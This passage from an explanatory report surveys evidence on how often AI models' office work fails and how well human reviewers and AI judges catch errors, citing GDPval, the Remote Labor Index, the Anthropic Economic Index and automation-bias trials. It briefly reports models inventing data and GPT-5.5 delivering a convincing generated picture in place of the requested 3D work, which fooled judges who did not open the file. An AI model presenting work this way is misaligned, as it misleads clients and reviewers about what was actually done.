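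He and colleagues therefore also looked at bug fixes. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold with AI use, faster than new features (2.1-fold) or pull requests overall (1.8-fold). AI may have been introducing more bugs, or developers may finally have had time to fix old ones. The researchers couldn't tell which because they had no access to the bug reports. They also looked at what developers did in the week after merging an AI-written change. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same code repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. They seem to have been busier in general, with little sign of extra repair work. However, the researchers couldn't see which files each change touched, so they couldn't tell whether a fix repaired the AI's code or something else.

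## Success rates across kinds of office work

Most office work has no test suite or record of reverts, and it rarely has an answer key like the one AA-Omniscience uses to score factual questions. Somebody has to decide whether an assistant's market summary or training-day plan is good enough, so a published success rate depends on who judged the work and what they compared it with. Studies that span many occupations report rates from about 20% to over 70%, and the judges range from industry professionals to the AI model that did the work.

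### Claude's marks for its own conversations

The broadest data come from Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) covers a million conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat site, and a million requests that customers' software sent to Claude through the company's API. Both samples are from the same week in November 2025, and most of the conversations were with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to a summary by Anthropic (2026).

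To protect users' privacy, Claude itself read the anonymised transcripts and answered a fixed set of questions about each. It estimated how long the task would take a person working alone and how many years of schooling someone would need to understand the prompt. It also judged whether the task succeeded.

By this measure, Claude succeeded in 67% of chats and 49% of API requests. In chat, the rate was 78% for help with everyday personal matters and 61% for software development. The rate fell only slightly as tasks became more demanding, from 70% on tasks that needed less than a high-school education, such as basic questions about products, to 66% on college-level tasks, such as developing a plan for an analysis.

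Longer tasks failed more often, especially in the API data, where success fell from around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% on those that would take five hours or more. A straight line through the API data crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. The line for chat falls more slowly, and Appel and colleagues extrapolated that it would reach 50% at about 19 hours.

The API rate may be lower because nobody is there to correct a mistake. In a chat, a user can point out that a table has the wrong year and get a corrected table. Each API record is a single request and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, so Claude may have marked some unfinished steps as failures. The API sample also contains more computing tasks (52% against 36% in chat), but this probably explains little of the gap. If all computing tasks had the 61% success rate of software development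 in chat, their larger share would lower the average by only about 1.5 points.

### What a transcript leaves out

Suppose an employee asks Claude how much notice a contract requires, and Claude answers "30 days" when the contract requires 90. The employee says thanks and leaves. Nothing in the transcript shows the error, so Claude would probably count the conversation as a success. The measure can detect failures that the user complained about or that are obvious from the text, but it will tend to miss confident errors caused by missing context.

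Anthropic's validation doesn't remove this problem, because a researcher who reads the same transcript hasn't seen the contract either. For chat, a researcher marked a small set of transcripts that users had submitted with feedback, and the team compared those marks with Claude's. For the API, the team used internal and synthetic data. Claude's answers to a simple question about success matched the human marks better than its answers to a detailed one. Appel and colleagues claim only that their measures are right in direction, and warn against treating any as exact.

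Mistakes by the judge can also make two kinds of task look more alike than they are. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Claude recognises 90% of its successes and mistakes 40% of its failures for successes. If the true success rate is $T$, the measured rate is

$$0.9\,T + 0.4\,(1-T) = 0.4 + 0.5\,T.$$

A measured rate of 70% would then mean a true rate of 60%, and 66% would mean 52%, so the gap between simple and college-level tasks would be 8 points instead of 4. The gap would be wider still if Claude missed a larger share of the failures on specialist tasks, which seems likely.

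Users also choose which tasks to bring to Claude. If they avoid tasks they expect it to fail, the measured success rates will be higher than a firm would get by handing over all its work. A better model might not raise the measured rates, because people would respond by giving it harder tasks.

In the next edition of the index, published in March, Anthropic (2026) examined conversations from February 2026 and found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier succeeded about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. Some of that difference came from the tasks they chose, since it was closer to 3 points among people doing the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a company. After also controlling for the model, the country and the type of use, the difference was about 4 points.

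Experienced users may have learned what they need to tell Claude. But early adopters may have been more skilled to begin with, and people who got poor results may have stopped using Claude, which would leave them out of the data. Claude also judged the results, so the finding is only weak evidence that practice or training would reduce a firm's errors.

### Professionals who compare AI work with human work

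OpenAI used human judges instead. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from the work of 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on work they had done. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker must prepare a price quotation that meets certain World Health Organization standards. A typical task would take an expert about seven hours.

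OpenAI graded models on 220 of the tasks. A professional from the same occupation received the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, one of which was by a human expert. The professional then ranked the pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The blinding wasn't perfect, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time.

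In the original GDPval results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human work in 47.6% of comparisons. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties) (Brand and Burnham, 2026). Both models have since had several successors. Artificial Analysis (2026) has tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, on GDPval tasks, but it compares them only with one another, so its results can't show how often their work is as good as a professional's.

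### Why a win rate is not an error rate

The score compares the model's work with a human's, so a score of 74% doesn't mean that 26% of the model's work was wrong. The model's work can lose because the human's was better laid out, or win despite a mistake because the human made a worse one. If neither made any errors, the model might win half the comparisons on style, and it might also win half if both were wrong 30% of the time.

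OpenAI's follow-up on GPT-5 gives a better idea of how often the work was unusable. A second group of experts rated the severity of the failures in work that had lost to the human's. About 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Roughly 3% of all ratings were "catastrophic", which covers failures like a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the second expert thought the model's work was better than the human's. In the remaining 48% or so, the work was usable but weaker than the human's.

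GPT-5's win rate was 39%, so it lost at most 61% of its comparisons. Counting 29% of those losses as unfit for use and 3% as dangerous suggests that no more than about 18% of all its work was unfit for use and about 2% was dangerous. There are no equivalent figures for the human work because nobody rated how much of it was unfit for use.

Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't follow the instructions fully, and Gemini and Grok frequently failed to deliver a file they had promised. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. A manager would notice most of these faults on opening the document. All the models also sometimes invented data or miscalculated, and these errors are harder to see.

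Patwardhan and colleagues also worked out whether using a model saves time once somebody has to check the result. Let $H$ be the time an expert needs to do the task, $R$ the time to review the model's attempt, $M$ the model's own time and $w$ its win rate. If the expert redoes the task whenever the attempt isn't good enough, the expected time is

$$M + R + (1-w)\,H.$$

On average, $H$ was 404 minutes and $R$ was 109. GPT-5 needed about 4 minutes and had a 39% win rate, so the total is about 360 minutes, roughly a tenth less than $H$. GPT-4o won 12.5% of the time, which raises the total to about 464 minutes, longer than an expert would take without it. The break-even win rate is $(M+R)/H$, or about 28%. If 74% of attempts were good enough and the other figures stayed the same, the total would fall to about 219 minutes.

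This calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every inadequate piece of work, and it leaves out the harm from any serious mistake that gets through. It also assumes that the reviewer spends nearly two hours checking a task that takes under seven hours to do. A firm whose staff checked the output for only five minutes would save much more time, but the experts' judgments would no longer be a guide to the quality of the work it sent out.

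A pass rate is closer to what most firms want to know. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, each a long professional workflow with a verifiable outcome. The leading model, Gemini 4 Carbon, passes 45.9% of them. Its average score is 77.4%, presumably because tasks give some credit for partial success, so much of the work in the tasks it fails may be sound.

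### Shorter prompts

GDPval's prompts are unusually complete and often specify where in the files to find a figure, how to approach the problem and what format the result should have. To test how much this guidance helps, OpenAI rewrote the prompts without it, which cut them to 42% of their original length on average, and ran GPT-5 again. Human experts graded the results.

GPT-5 did worse with the short prompts, and Patwardhan and colleagues report that it struggled in particular to work out the missing context. This comparison is more informative than one between easy and hard tasks, because the tasks stayed the same and only the wording of the request changed. However, it covers only one model from 2025, on an early version of the task set.

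The test may also understate the problem in a real office. The shorter prompts still came with the reference files, so GPT-5 could have found the figures by searching those files more thoroughly. If an employee forgets to mention a signed amendment that isn't in the files, the model has no way to find it. GDPval also leaves out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or conversations with colleagues.

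Brand and Burnham compare GDPval with APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor that covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. APEX-Agents gives the model a realistic clutter of files, including duplicates and documents from unrelated projects. One task is to decide whether the data exposed in a breach counts as personal data under European law, and the folder also holds another client's files and privacy laws from elsewhere. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 30% in February 2026, when the top score on GDPval was 74%. The clutter can't explain the whole gap, because Mercor also revised the tasks to make them harder for models, and an AI model graded the answers against a checklist.

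### Whole freelance projects

Success rates are lower when AI is given an entire job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 projects, most of them collected from freelancers on the website Upwork. Each project consists of the client's brief, the input files and the work the professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, run the test.

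Three human evaluators compare the model's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. On the latest leaderboard from Scale Labs, Scale AI's research arm, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 21.25%, GPT-6 Astra 20.83% and Claude Fable 5.1 17.92%. The top two are one project apart, at 51 and 50 out of 240, so their order means little.

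Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is easy to reach when almost everything fails, as it did in the first round. Two people who each passed 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers also audited every piece of AI work that had passed, which is a better reason to trust the early scores.

Most of the faults in the first round were obvious. Of roughly 400 pieces of work, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% included corrupted or unusable files; some fell into more than one category. One system delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes.

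Newer models can fail in subtler ways. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a project that asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied a convincing picture, but it had made it with an image generator. The 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a crude, malformed block. An evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D file.

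### Why GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ so much

GPT-5 took both tests in 2025. It won about 39% of its comparisons on GDPval and completed 1.7% of the freelance projects. The best scores in February 2026, which Brand and Burnham put side by side, were just as far apart:

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of work | Mostly research and writing | Mostly design, video, 3D models and other visual work |
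| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | Dozens of file types, often several per project |
| Test for success | Graders rank it level with or above the human work | A reasonable client would accept it, and it meets the brief as well as the human work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% |

The projects take four times as long, but length alone probably doesn't account for the gap. The Center for AI Safety found that, within the Remote Labor Index, the newer models did as well or slightly better on projects that had taken professionals longer. The models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours.

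The type of output probably matters more. AI models are good at text and much weaker at checking a video or 3D model they have made. Their successes in the first round were often in report writing, data retrieval, audio editing or making images such as logos. Report writing and data retrieval are the closest of these to ordinary office work, so a firm that mainly produces documents shouldn't expect a failure rate as high as the nearly 80% reported.

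The standard for success has a less obvious effect. GDPval is the stricter test in one respect, because a usable report that is slightly worse than the human's loses, whereas a client might accept it. But a freelance client wants everything in the brief, so one bad component can make the whole project fail, much as one missed checklist item fails a whole task in Harvey's legal test.

The early scores on the Remote Labor Index also understated what models could do. Brand and Burnham report that the first systems were limited to one hour and had little of the relevant software. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the original budget as $30 per project. By the next big update, in July 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 464*), each model had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticised its drafts. The usual budget was $50, but Claude Fable 5, the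 best model in that round with 15.8%, had $150 because it cost more to run. Some of the rise since 2025 therefore comes from these extra resources, though models with many of them still scored about 4% in early 2026.

### When an AI model replaces the human judge

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened both pieces of work and decided whether a client would accept the model's. The team adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four older models matched the human one, about 3%. Then they tried it on two newer models:

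| Model | Pass rate, human judges | Pass rate, AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge overstated success by a factor of two to three, although it ranked the models in nearly the right order. It was accurate on the models used to set it up but became unreliable as the work improved, probably because faults were harder to see in better-looking work. The fake bathroom picture would fool any judge that didn't open the 3D file.

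This is a reason to be careful with the Economic Index, whose success rates all come from Claude's judgments. Reading a transcript is easier than operating design software, so the overstatement may be smaller there. But the result suggests trusting a model's judgments more for comparing groups than for measuring success rates. It is also a reason for firms to be wary of having one model mark another's work without a sample marked by humans for comparison.

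### Journalists who marked answers about the news

Someone who knows the subject can find faults that an ordinary user would miss. In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, had journalists assess AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and major accuracy problems, including outdated information, in 20%.

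The 45% includes answers that the journalists marked down for faults such as missing or misleading sources. More than half of the answers with a significant issue had no major accuracy problem. Sources matter in offices as well as newsrooms, because an employee who wants to check an answer will start with the source it cites.

Most people who ask about the news don't know the answer, so they would have accepted many of the faulty replies and appeared satisfied in a transcript. The rates are now dated because developers have replaced the assistants of 2025 with newer models.

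### What predicts failure

Of the possible causes of poor AI work, missing context has the best evidence. GPT-5's work got worse when OpenAI shortened the prompts, and Sadi and colleagues had a similar result when they removed the subject from factual questions. Both tests changed one thing and kept the task the same. The harm will vary by model, because some are better at detecting missing details. HiL-Bench tests whether an agent recognises that information is missing and asks a suitable question. Scale Labs gives the leading model, Muse Wonder 1.0, a score of 80 and GPT-6 Astra 65.

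Some experimental evidence also supports unstated standards as a cause. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 a general prompt that spelled out what a professional would expect of a document and told it to inspect its work before submitting. Its win rate rose by 5 percentage points, and the share of its slide decks with glaring format errors fell from 86% to 64%. Because the prompt both set out standards and asked for a check, the experiment can't separate their effects. Other evidence is less direct. Mazeika and colleagues abandoned detailed checklists because work could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, and software maintainers rejected many changes that had passed their tests.

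The claim that recency affects accuracy is mostly inferred from models' knowledge cutoffs. The journalists found outdated answers, but their headline figures don't separate those from other inaccuracies. None of these studies compared otherwise similar questions about old and new events. Web search helps, but it can make some test tasks too easy. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of GDPval's tasks ask for a forecast or analysis of a period now in the past, so a model with web access may be able to look up what happened.

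Task length is the most common explanation for failure, but the evidence conflicts. In the Economic Index, success fell as tasks got longer, steeply for API requests and gently for chats. GDPval win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and declined steadily after that. The Remote Labor Index showed no such decline. None of these studies varied length alone, and long tasks also tend to involve more files, instructions and unstated expectations. A short task can also be impossible for the model if it lacks the necessary information, as with the notice question when the contract is missing.

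## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

Most of the success rates above describe AI work before anyone in the organisation has checked it. A reviewer can lower the error rate by correcting mistakes, or raise it by changing right answers to wrong ones. Let $e$ be the share of outputs that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong outputs that reviewers catch and correct, and $f$ the share of right outputs that they spoil. The error rate after review is

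$$e(1-d) + (1-e)f.$$

Review therefore reduces errors only if $ed$ is greater than $(1-e)f$. Suppose reviewers correct 60% of the wrong outputs and spoil 2% of the right ones, for example by "correcting" a 90-day notice period to the more usual 30 days. This is what happens to 1,000 outputs at three error rates:

| Wrong before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
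| 200 (20%) | 120 | 16 | 96 (9.6%) |
| 50 (5%) | 30 | 19 | 39 (3.9%) |
| 20 (2%) | 12 | 19.6 | 27.6 (2.76%) |

The same reviewers halve the errors of a poor model but add errors to the output of a good one. They introduce as many errors as they correct when the model's error rate is $e = f/(d+f)$, which is about 3.2% here. A firm that adopts a better model may therefore find that its reviewers now introduce more errors than they correct, even though they work as they did before.

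The formula counts all errors equally, which can be unfair to reviewers. A reviewer who removes an invented court case but introduces a spelling mistake has still improved the document. To use the formula, a firm has to know $d$ and $f$, which it can measure only on outputs whose errors it already knows. Researchers have created such outputs by writing deliberately wrong AI advice and giving it to people.

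### Physicians given wrong diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

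Graders scored the physicians' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians given unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those given some faulty advice averaged 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. The first group's top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%.

These averages understate the effect of wrong advice, because half of the advice the second group received was sound. If that group did as well as the first group on the three unaltered cases, its first-choice diagnosis was right in only about 62% of the altered cases. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some of those correct diagnoses may have come from physicians who never saw the wrong advice.

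The training clearly didn't fully protect the physicians from the AI's errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped. It also had no group without AI, and the physicians might have done even worse with no recommendations.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), by Shaw and Nave of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, included people who worked alone. Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. This is close to automation bias, but it refers to a broader habit of letting the AI replace one's own reasoning.

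In the first experiment, 359 people in a university laboratory answered seven questions, each with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About a third of the participants worked alone. The others could consult GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some questions and the obvious wrong answer to others, chosen at random.

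People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to the AI got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. Their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, although about half of the AI's answers were wrong.

Participants consulted the AI on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 79.8% of its wrong answers. That figure overstates the AI's influence, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

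The figures also give a rough idea of how these people would perform as reviewers. They overrode 20.2% of the wrong answers they saw and 7.3% of the right ones. Even if every override of a wrong answer had corrected it, they would have fixed more errors than they introduced only if the AI was wrong more than about 27% of the time.

Money and feedback together helped people catch many more AI errors. In the third experiment, which had 450 online participants, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and got immediate feedback on every answer. They overrode 42.3% of wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and were slightly more likely to follow right advice. By the same rough calculation, the break-even error rate fell from 38% to 16%. But even this group got only 45.5% of questions right when the AI was faulty, compared with 64.2% on a question where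 they had no AI. The group received both money and feedback, so the experiment doesn't show how much each helped, and few office workers get either so promptly.

GPT-4o is an old model, but this matters less than usual because the researchers chose which of its answers would be wrong. The task is a bigger difference from office work, because people can check a puzzle answer by working it out from the question, but they need the contract to check an answer like "30 days".

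### Flagging an error without changing anything

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured how well people catch AI errors in work that requires judgment. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 educational videos and scored them on ten criteria. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons, with a warning that the AI could be wrong. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, which gave 26 usable planted errors.

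The participants disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's accurate scores. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors.

Participants rarely changed their own scores, whether the AI was right or wrong. Dong and colleagues interpret this as people noticing errors but not acting on them. But participants had scored each video before they saw the AI's view, so when the AI was wrong, keeping their own score was often the right response.

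In an office, a reviewer could similarly flag a doubtful output for a second look instead of rewriting it. That keeps $f$ down, because a false alarm takes up time but doesn't spoil a right answer. Flagging works less well when errors are rare. At the rates in this study, if a model is wrong 2% of the time, about 92% of flags would be false alarms, and the people checking them might soon stop taking them seriously.

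### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known summary of such experiments. It combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Its measure, Hedges' $g$, is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, corrected for small samples.

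People working with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better ($g = -0.23$). Compared with the better of the two, combinations did worse on tasks that involved choosing between fixed options ($g = -0.27$) and better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image ($g = 0.19$), though this gain could be due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

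Who was better alone mattered more. If people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$). If the AI outperformed people, adding them made its results worse ($g = -0.54$). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study by Cabrera and colleagues, which used an AI with the same accuracy on different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
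| Classify birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was wrong 27% of the time on both tasks. On the hotel reviews, people replaced more right answers with wrong ones than the reverse. On the birds, they brought the error rate down to 10%, so they corrected at least 17 of every 27 errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The BCG consultants are an exception, because they were better than GPT-4 at the Kleding case and still did worse with the model than without it.

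Those results are now mostly of historical interest, since few of the experiments used generative AI. They may also have been out of date because, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out, Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023.

The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), AI agents search for experiments, read them and extract the results. By 26 October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone ($g = -0.35$). The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. Its margin of error overlaps with that of the 2024 figure, so there's no good evidence that combining people with AI has become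 less effective.

The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of this pipeline themselves, and call this a sanity check. The comparison is also somewhat harsh on the combinations, because picking the better of two scores after the experiment favours whichever was higher by chance. Still, the two analyses reached similar conclusions from almost entirely different studies.

### When to keep the reviewer

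Skilled reviewers are most valuable when they know something the model doesn't. An HR manager who knows that the contract requires 90 days' notice will immediately notice if the model writes "30 days". People can also help when the model has most of the information. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order with the help of a standard algorithm. When a language model also advised them, they scored about 10% higher than either the language model or people without its advice.

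Reviewers can make results worse when the model is more accurate than they are. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, asked 50 physicians to diagnose written cases. Physicians with GPT-4 scored about the same as those without it (medians of 76% and 74%), but GPT-4 scored 92% when the researchers gave it the cases directly. Because the study used so few cases, GPT-4's advantage over physicians without it could be from 2 to 30 percentage points.

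*Human Review as the AI Bottleneck* (Fuqua, 2026) describes a more recent Yale trial with over 500 professionals. Stronger models produced better work, but the advantage disappeared once people reviewed it, often because reviewers edited the best work back towards the average. This is a second-hand account on a blog, so it deserves less weight than the other results until someone checks it against the original study.

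Specialists can also miss errors that a model catches. One of the videos that Dong and colleagues used put DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI flagged the mistake, but all 12 human raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One of them admitted lacking the knowledge to judge it.

A firm can test which of the two positions holds for a given task by using cases with known answers. It can compare the scores of the model alone, the reviewer alone, and the reviewer after seeing the model's answers. If the reviewer who has seen the model's answers scores lower than the model alone, review is adding more errors than it removes. The test needs to include cases where the deciding fact is missing from the model's documents, in about the same proportion as in real work. A diagnosis written up for a study contains the relevant facts, so a model's better score there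 is weak evidence about how it would handle questions that depend on an amendment in a database. A reviewer who scores lower than the model on complete cases might still be essential for incomplete ones.

The separate argument that somebody must be accountable for the result is a good reason to name a responsible person, but it doesn't show that the person will catch errors. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, similarly treats human oversight as one more stage of verification, whose reliability also has to be established.

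### What raises the detection rate

The most direct evidence for telling reviewers where to look comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 follow-up to the trial by Qazi and colleagues. Seventy-two physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, as well as an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of judgments by three language models from different families.

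The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show whether the overall accuracy figure or the traffic light caused the difference. A traffic light like this would also fail on the notice question, because three models that hadn't been given the contract could all approve "30 days".

Another approach is to make reviewers reach their own answer before they see the AI's. Dong and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that designs that force people to think, including this one, can reduce overreliance on AI. In Dong and colleagues' own study, raters scored videos before seeing the AI's view, and their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw it. But no group rated the videos a second time without the AI, and none saw the AI's scores first, so the study doesn't test whether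 judging first helps. The method is plausible for high-stakes work, but the reviewer has to do much of the task again.

*Source links* are supposed to make checking quicker. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues on theoretical grounds that people who can find an error faster will let fewer through, but didn't test this on people. A link helps only if it leads to the document that settles the question and somebody opens it. An explanation from the model is a weaker aid. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations in 2024. Their 2026 analysis found that people gained more from AI that gave explanations, but this is only a correlation across studies.

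A firm can also plant known errors in the work it sends to reviewers. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) proposes a procedure for scientific work in which a checker independently establishes the right answer, keeps a verified copy, introduces one known error and recomputes the quantities from the original inputs. The paper gives no evidence that this improves review. A firm can use the planted errors to measure $d$ and the unaltered outputs to measure $f$. Planted errors might also raise detection if reviewers learn which ones they missed, since feedback was part of what helped in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. However, participants in that experiment got feedback on every answer, while a firm can give it only on items it has planted or checked.

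Evidence is mixed on whether giving reviewers narrower questions helps them catch errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. With an ordinary log of the agent's steps, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, which should have made it easier to spot an assumption such as a notice period. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. A firm that relied on staff feedback could easily conclude, wrongly, that the display had made reviews more accurate.

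*Autonomous Research Agents* describes a large 2025 study in which an AI narrowed the options people could choose from, and the people and the AI together did better than either alone. This suggests that limiting what a person has to decide may help more than giving them a clearer list to read, though one result isn't enough to be confident.

AI reviewers could catch some of what people miss. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. In all seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the study gives $d$ but not $f$. Using all the systems together would probably raise both.

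### Reviewers with too much to read

Detection also depends on how long reviewers look. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of finding an error within $V$ minutes is

$$1 - \exp(-V/\kappa),$$

where $\kappa$ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. If $\kappa$ is 5 minutes, a reviewer who spends 10 minutes on each document catches 86% of errors. If the number of documents quadruples and the reviewer's hours stay the same, each gets 2.5 minutes and the detection rate falls to 39%. Real reviewers don't search at random, so the exact numbers matter less than the direction.

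Mary Tate and Haibo Yang of Victoria University of Wellington describe this kind of overload in *Like drinking from a firehose*, drawing on an industry panel and conversations with organisations. Someone who knows little about a subject can now use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert then has to spend hours correcting it. The drafter used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, but according to Tate and Yang, the reviewer now does more than 80%.

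Some reviewers told Tate and Yang that they sometimes have to "let it go" because they can't keep up. Tate and Yang also report burnout and high turnover among experts, and warn that the experts' replacements may be junior staff who trust AI more and approve its work faster. Their article is a commentary rather than a measured study, so the 80/20 figures are best treated as impressions. Records from the customer-support software company in He and colleagues' study also suggest that reviewers can't keep up, since the number of changes there that no human reviewed grew ninefold.

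Time pressure clearly lowered accuracy in Shaw and Nave's second experiment, which gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per question. Among participants who used the AI at least twice, accuracy on questions where the AI was wrong fell from 20.4% to 12.1% under the time limit. Accuracy also fell when the AI was right, so the time limit seems to have hurt their performance overall. There was no reliable evidence that the limit made them worse at telling good advice from bad.

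Reviewers may also spend less time checking because they expect fewer errors. Lijo tested this with an AI model as the reviewer, which checked briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no wrong figures got through. When it gave a tenth of the true rate, the model checked seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong one. As Lijo acknowledges, the experiment did not test people. But it shows that a reviewer can catch far fewer errors without becoming less skilled, and a firm that tells its staff a new model is nearly perfect may get the same result.

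### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems. These include systems for selecting job applicants, assessing creditworthiness and some kinds of police work. A system that ranks job applicants would usually count as high-risk, but an assistant that answers staff questions about notice periods usually would not.

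The article requires developers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use it, override its decisions and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Article 26 also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

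These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an EU law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, given that physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed wrong advice. The article sets no minimum detection rate and doesn't require organisations to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. But a firm that tested its reviewers with planted errors would have much better evidence that its oversight works than one that could only show that somebody approved each output.

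## How an organisation can map which tasks need checking

To make a verification map, a firm lists its tasks, grades a sample of outputs and compares the cost of checking with the cost of errors. It then needs an ongoing audit to detect when the map is out of date. The error rates and costs in the worked examples are illustrative, so a firm would have to measure its own.

### Listing outputs and where their facts lie

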